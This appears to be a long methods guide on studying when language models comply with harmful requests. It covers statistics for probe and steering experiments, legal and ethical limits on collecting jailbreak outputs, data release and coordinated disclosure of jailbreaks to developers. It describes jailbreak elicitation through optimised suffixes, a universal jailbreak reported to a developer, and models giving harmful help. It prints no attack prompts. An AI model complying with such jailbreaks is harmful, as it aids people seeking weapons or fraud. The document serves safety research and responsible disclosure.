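For 11 of 14 it runs from 57.1 to 100.1 per cent, which is impossible. For 50 of 50 it has no width at all, as if 50 harmless requests had settled the matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations with known answers. Even with 100 questions, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with *z* = 1.96 is

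$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Result | Count | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-accepted replies that the detector caught | 13 of 14 | 92.9% | 69–99% |
| Flagged replies that were harmful-accepted | 13 of 40 | 32.5% | 20–48% |
| Harmful-accepted replies that steering blocked | 11 of 14 | 78.6% | 52–92% |
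| Harmless requests still answered | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |

The intervention may thus block between about half and nine-tenths of such replies, and it could still spoil up to 7 per cent of harmless answers. The Wilson formula doesn't apply to F1, because F1 isn't a simple proportion. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues suggest gives a range of about 0.32 to 0.63 for F1 with the counts above.

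These intervals cover only chance variation. Xu tried several steering strengths on the same 14 requests and reported 1.5 as the best trade-off. Choosing the strength this way tends to make the result look better than it would on new requests. At a strength of 0.5, steering blocked 10 of the 14, and all 10 became refusals. At 1.5, it blocked 11, of which 9 became refusals and 2 fell into the "other" category.

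Those two replies need reading. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) warns that strong interventions can produce broken text that a safety classifier may still judge unsafe. A broken reply could therefore count as blocked or as harmful, depending on the classifier.

Xu included a useful control by rerunning all 14 requests at a strength of zero. All of them again produced harmful-accepted replies, so rerunning alone doesn't explain the effect. A random vector of the same length would have been a useful second control. In Ball and colleagues' experiments on other models, random vectors stopped 29 to 43 per cent of successful jailbreaks. Xu's whole interval lies above that range, which suggests the direction mattered, but only a test on the same model could confirm it.

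### Fewer independent examples than replies

The Wilson formula treats every example as independent, but examples of harmful compliance often aren't. Two requests may ask for the same thing in different words, or ten replies may come from one request. The elicitation method may also link otherwise unrelated requests. In Xu's study, the search for suffixes reused its best result as a starting point for later requests, so the suffixes behind the 47 successes may be closely related.

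Biologists have the same problem when they measure many cells from a few animals. Sikkel, Francis and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, give a formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would carry the same information. For *n* clusters of *m* examples each, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

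Here *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that is between clusters. It is 0 if members of a cluster are no more alike than members of different clusters, and 1 if all members of a cluster are identical. Their example has 10 animals with 20 cells each and a *ρ* of 0.5. The 200 cells provide as much information as 200/10.5, or about 19, independent observations.

Now suppose that a researcher has 200 harmful-accepted replies, ten from each of 20 requests.

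| Intraclass correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 1 | 20 |

The last row applies to hidden states at the end of the prompt, which all ten replies to a request share. For hidden states during the reply, *ρ* will be lower, and the researcher has to estimate it from the data.

The formula assumes clusters of equal size. Where sizes differ, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the mean size if the sizes vary little, or the largest size for a cautious estimate. The cautious estimate makes sense if a single disguise produced most of the successes.

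Clusters can also be nested, with replies grouped by request and requests grouped by method family. Sikkel and colleagues measured brief calcium signals in cells from healthy rats and rats with heart failure. The difference in signal strength between the two groups was statistically significant when they treated every signal as independent (*p* < 0.001), but not when they accounted for both the cell and the rat (*p* = 0.239).

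Language-model tests show the same effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that correcting for related questions made standard errors three times as large on a reading test with several questions per passage, and almost twice as large on a set of maths problems in many languages. A jailbreak study that translates each request into several languages is structured like the maths set.

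With few clusters, the corrected standard errors are still too small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size. Larger studies can use simpler methods. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which evaluates a defence on 3,738 conversations, reports Wilson intervals for each test set and a bootstrap interval for the overall average. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the data, with conversations clustered by the harmful behaviour requested.

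### Splitting by request and by method

Related examples cause a second problem when they fall in both the training and test sets. A probe can then score well by recognising a request or a disguise from its training data.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) compared two ways of choosing test examples for a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model processes. With a random split, accuracy was 100 per cent, and 70.1 per cent of the test examples shared their first 50 characters with a training example. When the test examples came mostly from three attack types absent from training, accuracy fell to 75.5 per cent.

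Probes on hidden states have the same weakness. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.997 on test data from the same collections as its training data, but 0.912 on collections left out of training. *False Sense of Security* (2025) also warns that near-perfect scores on familiar data overstate how well probes detect malicious requests.

The first rule is to keep everything derived from one request on the same side of the split, including rewordings, translations, repeated replies and any matched harmless request. Researchers should also check for exact duplicates, since Wu and Wei's dataset contained 1,184 harmful requests that appeared more than once. This split tests whether a probe works on new requests when the methods used to obtain compliance are already in its training data.

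A probe also needs a test on an unfamiliar method family, as Kirch and colleagues showed with held-out methods. If the same requests appear under every method, the test requests must also be excluded from the training set. Otherwise the probe may recognise a request from training even when the method is new.

Each request had only one reply, so Xu's split never put the same request in both the training and test sets, but related suffixes could appear in both. To prevent this, a researcher could group the suffixes by the earlier ones they started from, then hold out each group in turn. This would test all 47 harmful-accepted replies once, instead of only 14. If steering blocked 37 of the 47, about the same share as before, the interval would narrow from 52–92 per cent to 65–88 per cent, though dependence within groups would widen it again. In each round, the researcher would have to choose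 the layer, threshold and steering strength again, using only that round's training data.

Holding out one family at a time can't correct for a sample in which one family supplies nearly all the successes. Holding out that family leaves almost no successes to train on, and the other rounds mostly test how a probe trained on that family performs on the others.

### What rebalancing can and can't fix

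When compliance is rare, a classifier can score well by nearly always predicting refusal. Researchers can prevent this by giving compliant examples more weight, or by training on equal numbers of compliant and refusing examples, as Kirch and colleagues did.

Rebalancing would also help with a bias in Xu's method, which measures the distance from each test reply to its five nearest training replies in each group. The five nearest of 526 refusals will tend to be closer than the five nearest of 33 harmful-accepted replies, even if both groups cover the same region. This may help explain why the harmful-accepted test replies seemed no closer to their own group, at an average distance of 2.976, than to the refusals, at 2.911. Measuring the distances to 33 randomly drawn refusals, and repeating this over many draws, would make the comparison fair.

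Rebalancing adds no information about compliance. Copying each of the 33 harmful-accepted replies 16 times gives 528 examples, but the effective sample size is still at most 33. If the researcher copies the replies before splitting the data, copies of the same reply can end up in both the training and test sets.

Discarding refusals has a cost too. If both groups have the same spread *σ*, the variance of the difference between their averages, along any one axis, is

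$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{accepted}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{refused}}}\right)$$

With Xu's training set, the bracketed term is 0.032. Cutting the refusals to 33 raises it to 0.061. Doubling the refusals lowers it by only 3 per cent, while doubling the harmful-accepted replies lowers it by 47 per cent. It is therefore best to keep all the refusals when estimating averages and to put any further effort into collecting more harmful-accepted replies.

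The test set should keep its natural proportions, or the researcher should convert the results back to them. Xu's detector would have a precision of 89 per cent on a balanced test set, but on replies like those in the thesis it would raise two false alarms for every genuine case.

### Planning the number of attempts

To collect 200 harmful-accepted examples at a true yield of 4 per cent, a researcher should expect to make 200/0.04, or 5,000, attempts before allowing for labelling losses. If the judge misses a quarter of the genuine examples, as FAR.AI's graders did on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number of attempts rises to about 6,700.

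With 5,000 independent attempts, the researcher will by chance fall short of the target of 200 about half the time, and would need about 5,600 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of reaching it. The yield is a larger source of uncertainty because the researcher usually has to estimate it from a pilot.

| Pilot result | 95% interval for the yield | Attempts needed for 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100 | 1.6–9.8% | 2,000–13,000 |
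| 40 of 1,000 | 3.0–5.4% | 3,700–6,800 |

The attempts should also cover many requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of success rates between requests with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters *a* and *b* set the average and how unequal the requests are. From 100 samples, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. Under such a distribution, the chance that a request succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

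$$1-\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i}$$

Suppose a researcher makes 25 attempts at each of 200 requests, with an average yield of 4 per cent. If every request has that same yield, the expected 200 successes come from about 128 different requests. If the yields are very unequal (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 2.4), they come from only about 46. These cases can't be distinguished with one attempt per request, so a pilot should include several attempts at each.

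When estimating an average, new requests usually improve the estimate more than extra replies to the same requests. In an example by Miller, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second reply per question lowers the variance by a third, and no number of replies lowers it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance, and adding more questions can bring it as close to zero as needed.

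Repetition is still necessary when a study labels requests rather than individual replies. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the label of a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label among 20 replies 92.5 per cent of the time, and that reaching 95 per cent agreement took at least three replies. If only one request in twenty usually gets a harmful answer, an error rate of 7.5 per cent could produce more wrong labels than there are such requests.

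### How much more data helps

Wu and Wei measured how probes improve with more labels. They built six datasets with up to a million labels each and trained probes on 20 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the label, so the classes were balanced and a probe gained little from general differences in style. They defined a probe's error *E* as 1 minus its AUROC, so random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

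For a simple probe on the last token, the error after *D* labels follows

$$E(D)=E_{\min}+(0.5-E_{\min})\,\frac{D_0^{\,g}}{D_0^{\,g}+D^{\,g}}$$

*E*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest error that the probe can reach on that model, and *D*<sub>0</sub> is the number of labels needed to get halfway from guessing to that error. The exponent *g* sets how gradually the probe improves. When the task was to judge whether a statement is true, Qwen2.5 7B had a *D*<sub>0</sub> of 99 and a *g* of 0.61. With those values, the probe covers the following share of the distance from guessing to *E*<sub>min</sub>.

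| Labels | Example | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 33 accepted and 33 refused | 44% |
| 400 | 200 accepted and 200 refused | 70% |
| 4,000 | 2,000 accepted and 2,000 refused | 91% |

Going from Xu's 33 harmful-accepted training examples to 200 would therefore be well worth the effort, while the next tenfold increase would bring a smaller gain. However, the labelled replies have to be distinct. If 200 harmful-accepted replies carry only as much information as 36 independent ones, and the refusals are equally repetitive, the probe might reach only about 45 per cent with 400 labels, instead of 70.

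A simple probe is also better suited to a small sample. Wu and Wei's other probe, which reads every layer at every token, needed 2,132 labels to get halfway on the same model and task. It outperformed the last-token probe only once it had 10,000 to 32,000 labels, depending on the model.

Tasks differ in difficulty far more than rules of thumb suggest. The next table shows how many labels the all-layer probe needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, in plain text and inside a jailbreak.

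| Model | Plain requests, AUROC 0.80 | Plain requests, AUROC 0.90 | Inside a jailbreak, AUROC 0.80 | Inside a jailbreak, AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 210 | 7,100 | 12,000 | Not reached |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 920 | 5,000 | Not reached |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32 or fewer | 120 | 540 | 20,000 |

The figures are a rough guide for a study of compliance, because none of the six tasks tested whether the model would comply. In the jailbreak data, every example ended with the same refusal, and the label depended only on the request. The main results also come from base models. At 100,000 labels, chat versions of Qwen2.5 had 13 to 40 per cent less error than their base versions when judging truth, so a safety-tuned model might need fewer labels than the tables suggest.

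The jailbreak figures also come from tests on familiar methods. Wu and Wei kept each pair of requests on one side of the split but used the same pool of 261 jailbreak templates and encodings for training and testing. The curves therefore don't show how many labels a probe needs to work on a new family of methods. A researcher with that goal would probably gain more from examples of several other families than from thousands more of the same one.

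## Ethical and legal limits on collecting and sharing examples

Collecting 200 harmful-accepted examples means creating 200 pieces of harmful text, and often some working jailbreaks. Before the first attempt, the researcher should decide which of these the study can omit and find out whose permission it needs for the rest.

### Safer substitutes and excluded harms

Some studies need no harmful replies. To separate two directions whose effects add, researchers can use harmless requests that the model refuses. They can also test an analysis on a harmless stand-in before applying it to real data, which can prevent needless collection. If a study of refusal followed the curve from Wu and Wei's truth task, for example, going from 200 to 2,000 examples per group would improve the probe less than the first 200 did, but would require 1,800 more harmful replies.

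Studies that do need real examples rarely need the most dangerous ones. Writing fake reviews and explaining how to make a nerve agent are both failures to refuse, but a leaked fake review does little damage. Results from mild requests might not apply to severe harms, though, since Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between risk categories. Some requests, like the dating-app question, are also so mild that answering them isn't a failure.

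Requests for something clearly wrong that anyone could do without help, such as writing a threatening letter about a neighbour's hedge, are a reasonable compromise. Researchers can label the responses reliably, and the responses contain little that a criminal could use. These requests can't show how a model handles questions about weapons. Studying those questions suits teams that already have secure facilities and subject experts.

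### Permission from the provider

Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, an AI safety nonprofit, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. A researcher who does it without permission could lose their account and be unable to finish the study.

Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow stated rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their standard security programmes. A safe harbour also binds only the company that gives it, so prosecutors can still take action, as can other companies whose models the researcher uses in the same study.

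A researcher might collect replies from an open-weight model on a private machine, then send them to a commercial model for grading. The commercial provider's terms apply to these grading requests, which contain harmful text. Running the grading model locally avoids this, although an open-weight model's licence may also restrict its use.

Developers' access schemes permit some kinds of work. Anthropic has described giving some users models whose output its classifiers don't restrict. It vets these users by hand, checking that the organisation is legitimate, that it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. Access without classifiers would let a researcher see the model's own refusals, but the usage policies seem to still apply, since the vetting covers policy compliance.

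Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, authorise something narrower. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers that the company had not yet deployed. That invitation doesn't cover collecting hundreds of ordinary failures. A bounty may also prevent publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's rules, under which a non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, completions and findings. A researcher should therefore tell the provider what the study's subjects are, how many requests it will make, how the data will be stored and what will be released, and get the answer in writing.

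University ethics boards mainly review research on people, so a board may decide that questioning a model falls outside its remit. The people who write the attacks or read the replies still need protection. Students in particular may find it hard to refuse a teacher who asks them to take part. A board's approval doesn't override the provider's terms or the law, so the researcher has to comply with those as well.

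### Why sexual material involving children is different

Researchers can reduce the risk from most harmful text by storing it securely, but creating or possessing sexual images of children is a crime however they are stored. UK AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that the British ban applies in all contexts and covers synthetic images of children who don't exist. Developers therefore can't test directly whether their models would produce such images, and most have relied on indirect and imperfect methods.

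Testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal images, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) points out.

Researchers who work only with text may also break the law. Under section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, it is an offence to possess any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. A saved model reply could be such an item. Having a legitimate reason to possess it is a defence, but the person charged has to prove that reason.

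The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a route to lawful testing, though only part of it is in force. The table lists the most relevant provisions.

| Provision | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Power to create a defence for authorised testers | In force since 29 June 2026 | Lets ministers write regulations that protect people they have authorised |
| Offence of making or possessing a program adapted to generate child abuse images | Not yet in force | Carries up to five years in prison |
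| Wider offence of possessing written guidance | Not yet in force | Extends section 69 to guidance on creating such images |

The power to create a defence protects no one until ministers make the regulations and then authorise a particular tester. They do not appear to have made any regulations by early December 2026. University researchers may not be among the first to benefit, because AISI expects the government to authorise a few organisations, and *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

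The eventual defence could cover more than images of children. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another peer, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) announced amendments on testing models for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. The Act's list of relevant offences also includes section 69, so regulations could protect people who test whether a language model gives written guidance on abuse.

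The Act allows ministers to set conditions on an authorisation, withdraw it, charge fees and make it a crime to breach the conditions. AISI plans to help design safeguards that prevent material from leaking, set boundaries for the tests and protect researchers' wellbeing. The Act also requires that testing aim to find out whether a technology can create prohibited material or whether someone has adapted it to do so. A study of why a model failed to refuse has a different purpose, and it isn't clear that the defence would cover it.

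International teams can't rely on the law in only one partner's country. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes how American and British law differ on AI-generated abuse images. A file that one team member may lawfully hold could be a crime for a colleague in another country to possess.

For an academic study, the safest course is to leave the subject out, although the study then can't show how refusal works there. The researcher should remove it from the list of requests, check for other requests that might lead the model towards it, and agree with a lawyer beforehand on what to do if the model produces such material anyway. Nobody should attach such material to a flaw report. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, that asks about such material in its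 first step and directs people to the authorities instead of accepting it.

### Creating less harmful text

Stopping the model early is the simplest way to limit how much harmful text it produces. Xu, for example, generated only a short opening for each reply. An opening usually shows whether the model is refusing and contains little that anyone could misuse, but it may not show whether the model would have gone on to give real help.

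A researcher can measure this uncertainty by completing a random sample of the openings. Suppose 300 of 5,000 replies open with agreement, and the researcher completes 50 of them and finds that 30 give real help. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for that share is 46 to 72 per cent, so the 5,000 attempts would probably have produced between about 140 and 220 harmful replies if all the openings had been completed. The study creates only 30 harmful replies, but these are also its only verified examples, because nobody knows which of the other 250 openings would have led to help.

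Researchers who study the hidden states at the end of the prompt need each reply only for its label, but they have to keep the text until a person has checked that label. Deleting each reply as soon as software has judged it would prevent leaks, but nobody could then correct the software's mistakes. Its harmful-accepted labels can be wrong about half the time when compliance is rare.

Until then, harmful text belongs on an encrypted drive that only named people can open, with no automatic copying to shared folders or cloud backups. It also ends up in notebook outputs, error logs and messages between colleagues, so the rules have to cover those too. Isolated storage makes collaboration slower and rules out using commercial models as judges. An access log takes little effort to keep and can help trace a leak, though it won't prevent one.

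A date for deleting the replies works best if the researcher sets it before collection starts and ties it to an event, for example six months after publication. Anyone who questions a label after that date will have to generate the reply again. With an open-weight model, the saved prompts, settings and random seeds may be enough to regenerate it. This helps replication, but it also means deleting the replies gives little protection unless the researcher also guards the prompts.

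### Protecting the people who read the replies

An automatic judge can spare human labellers much of the reading. At the yield and error rates in the earlier precision example, it would flag about 435 of 5,000 replies. At two minutes per reply, labellers would need 167 hours to read all 5,000. Reading only the flagged replies would take about 14.5 hours, plus time to read a sample of the rejected ones.

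Labellers should know which subjects they will face before they agree to take part, and they should be able to skip a subject without losing pay. Short sessions and access to counselling also help. These protections can leave gaps in the data. For example, if only one labeller is willing to read replies about self-harm, the study can't measure agreement on that subject.

Asking an expert whether a dangerous answer is correct creates a further hazard, because it produces a set of instructions with the mistakes marked. FAR.AI's labellers didn't judge technical accuracy, and most studies of refusal don't need that judgment. Without it, researchers can't estimate how dangerous an answer is, but that matters less when they are studying whether the model complies.

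### What to release

Researchers can share their work without publishing every reply.

| Release | What it lets others do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis code alone | Check the calculations and apply the method to their own data | They can't check the labels |
| Requests | Try the same requests on other models | Developers may train on them, and some contain harmful details |
| Labels | Recompute scores and intervals | Paired with altered prompts, they form a list of working jailbreaks |
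| Hidden states | Train and test probes without generating harmful text | States from the reply may reveal what it said |
| Redacted responses | See whether the model refused or tried to help | They can't judge whether the missing details were real help |
| Full responses after access checks | Recheck every label | Someone has to run the checks for years, and an approved user could still leak the text |

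Research teams differ in what they withhold. Li, Cao and their colleagues left the harmful replies out of their releases. FAR.AI published a taxonomy of jailbreaks and excerpts from real ones but deliberately held some attacks back, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

Open release helps most with finding mistakes. Mishra and colleagues, for example, exposed the mislabelled examples behind Zhao and colleagues' clustering result by repeating the procedure and judging new replies. Their work supports publishing requests and methods more than publishing the harmful text. But if nobody can repeat the procedure, because the model has gone offline or the attacks came from human conversations, outsiders need the original replies.

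Openness can also help defenders. A small team that lacks the resources to make thousands of attempts could train a monitor on someone else's examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples, so they want developers to share datasets. They propose secure sharing between companies, though, which would bring much of the benefit without making the data public.

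The obvious reason to restrict sharing is misuse, since a verified collection saves a criminal the work of eliciting replies and discarding the useless ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. How much risk a dataset would add depends on what it contains and how easily people could find the same information elsewhere.

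Restricting access also protects future research. Developers collect training text from the web, and a published dataset may end up in it. A later model could then learn to refuse those exact requests and look safer in tests than it is, or it could learn from the replies that assistants comply with harmful requests. Researchers can include a distinctive string that lets developers filter the files out, but this works only if developers search for the string and it remains in every copy. Researchers can also put the files in a password-protected archive and give the password in the documentation, which blocks most automated crawlers but still lets people open the files.

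Suppose a researcher has used public jailbreaks to obtain 200 verified harmful replies from an open-weight model. Of the replies, 160 concern petty fraud and harassment, 30 contain code for attacking computers, and 10 give chemical details that could help someone make a weapon.

The 160 mild replies can go into a password-protected archive, which would let outsiders check 80 per cent of the harmful-accepted labels. Misuse is a weak objection to sharing them, since anyone could write a fake café review. The 30 replies with code are harder to share safely, because readers need the full text to judge whether the code works, and an attacker could use that same text. Access checks suit these replies if an institution is willing to run them.

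The chemical replies have little scientific value as a separate group. Even if a probe caught all 10, the 95 per cent interval for its recall would run from 72 to 100 per cent. Publishing their text would therefore create a serious risk and add very little evidence. The researcher can release the labels and the hidden states from the end of the prompt, describe the subject in general terms, and delete the text after the audit. At most 5 per cent of the harmful-accepted labels would then be impossible to check.

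A researcher who is unsure can start with the narrower release, because they can publish more later but cannot recall copies other people have downloaded.

### Reporting a jailbreak that works on a live product

The invented dataset used public jailbreaks, but a study may also find a new one that works on a product people are using. Software security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and they agree when to publish. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a version for AI that would cover more than security vulnerabilities.

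Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends stating how often the relevant prompts produce the unwanted output. A report is more useful if it includes this rate and not only one striking success. Researchers who have kept records of their failed attempts can calculate it immediately.

Getting the report to the right people is harder. The next table gives the situation that Barton-Cooper and Gleave described in August 2026.

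| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, which requires acceptance and an NDA |
| Anthropic | A similar bounty for those subjects, and an open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside its products |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A general safety email address |
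| Meta | No disclosure programme that covers jailbreaks |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the SpaceXAI address evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers and has contacts inside them, but he found that they disputed the severity of findings and set their own timetables for fixes. Both men have a professional interest in better reporting channels, and one unanswered email can't establish how a company treats reports in general, so the programme rules they quote are stronger evidence than their experiences.

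Those rules indefinitely restrict what researchers can say. Anthropic's bounty forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's express consent, even after the jailbreaks are resolved. If a jailbreak also works on another company's model, it isn't clear that the finder may warn that company. A researcher who intends to publish a dataset should clarify what they may disclose before joining, since the agreement could cover the examples themselves.

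Developers also grade the severity of the jailbreaks reported to them, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to underrate severity, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing for a company that advertises its safeguards. They suggest that fear of lawsuits adds a similar incentive, since a record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. These incentives are plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that they explain any particular company's silence.

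Publishing a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could help criminals, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that researchers should withhold full prompts and harmful outputs. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score for how easily an attacker could obtain it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed, but not banning disclosure afterwards.

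Google rejects disclosure programmes for a different reason. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the company believes that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and relies on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers can sometimes block a whole class of attacks quickly. Both claims could be true, because a filter might stop a known attack within days while the model itself remains vulnerable for much longer. But slow repairs also depend on good reports, and Google's feedback button lets users flag a bad response without explaining how to reproduce it.

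An outside grade is a poor guide to whether a company has a suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Safety Index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, although only OpenAI and Anthropic accept such reports through dedicated programmes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs that let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed, with exceptions for governments and other affected developers. They also call for published grading criteria, appeals to an independent expert and channels that stay open all year. For the longer term, they propose a clearing house, an independent body that would receive reports, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer at the same time. After an agreed delay, it would help the finder publish.

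The model for a jailbreak clearing house is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has served as one for software vulnerabilities since 1988. A jailbreak clearing house would hold working attacks on many products, so it would need very good security. It would also need developers to accept its grades.

### Anthropic's cyber programme and FLARE-AI

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks already meets several of these demands. It grew out of the jailbreak that led to export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) attributes the jailbreak to researchers at Amazon and other companies. It reports that the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from accessing the model, and that Anthropic then withdrew it from public use.

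After restoring the model, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without an NDA, publish it once they have coordinated the timing with the company, and tell other developers about it. Participants receive no payment. The programme doesn't cover chemical or biological jailbreaks, which remain under the restrictive bounty.

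Anthropic also published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for capability gain and the three other properties described earlier. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is rated 0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated rating but can't lower it, which limits how far a developer could play down a finding after scoring it.

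The scale measures capability against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been severe, but one that does so today rates 0 because every scanner detects it. The same reasoning applies to stored examples, so a researcher who withheld replies containing code could review them after a year or two, when some may no longer offer an attacker anything new.

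Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were working with Anthropic on the scale for grading jailbreaks. Google is involved even though it doesn't run a programme to receive jailbreaks. The draft scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, and it seems not to have been replaced by early December 2026. Anthropic still grades the reports about its own model.

FLARE-AI is a tool for reporting one flaw to many companies. *FLARE-AI* (2026), the paper behind it, audited 12 existing reporting systems and found that groups which receive reports rarely share them with others. A person fills in six required fields, or up to 30 if they have more to tell, and the tool prepares one report for all the organisations the flaw affects. Reports can also go to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, CERT/CC experts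 will review them and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

The tool comes close to the proposed clearing house, but Zhu and colleagues released it in July 2026 as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Unless the tool confirms delivery to every affected company, a researcher should also contact each one directly and record when they did so.

Reporting a jailbreak of an open-weight model won't repair downloaded copies, but it can help the developer train the next version and help companies that host the current one add filters. If the researcher suspects that the jailbreak also works on closed products, it is safer to tell their developers and let them test it, since trying it could breach the products' terms.
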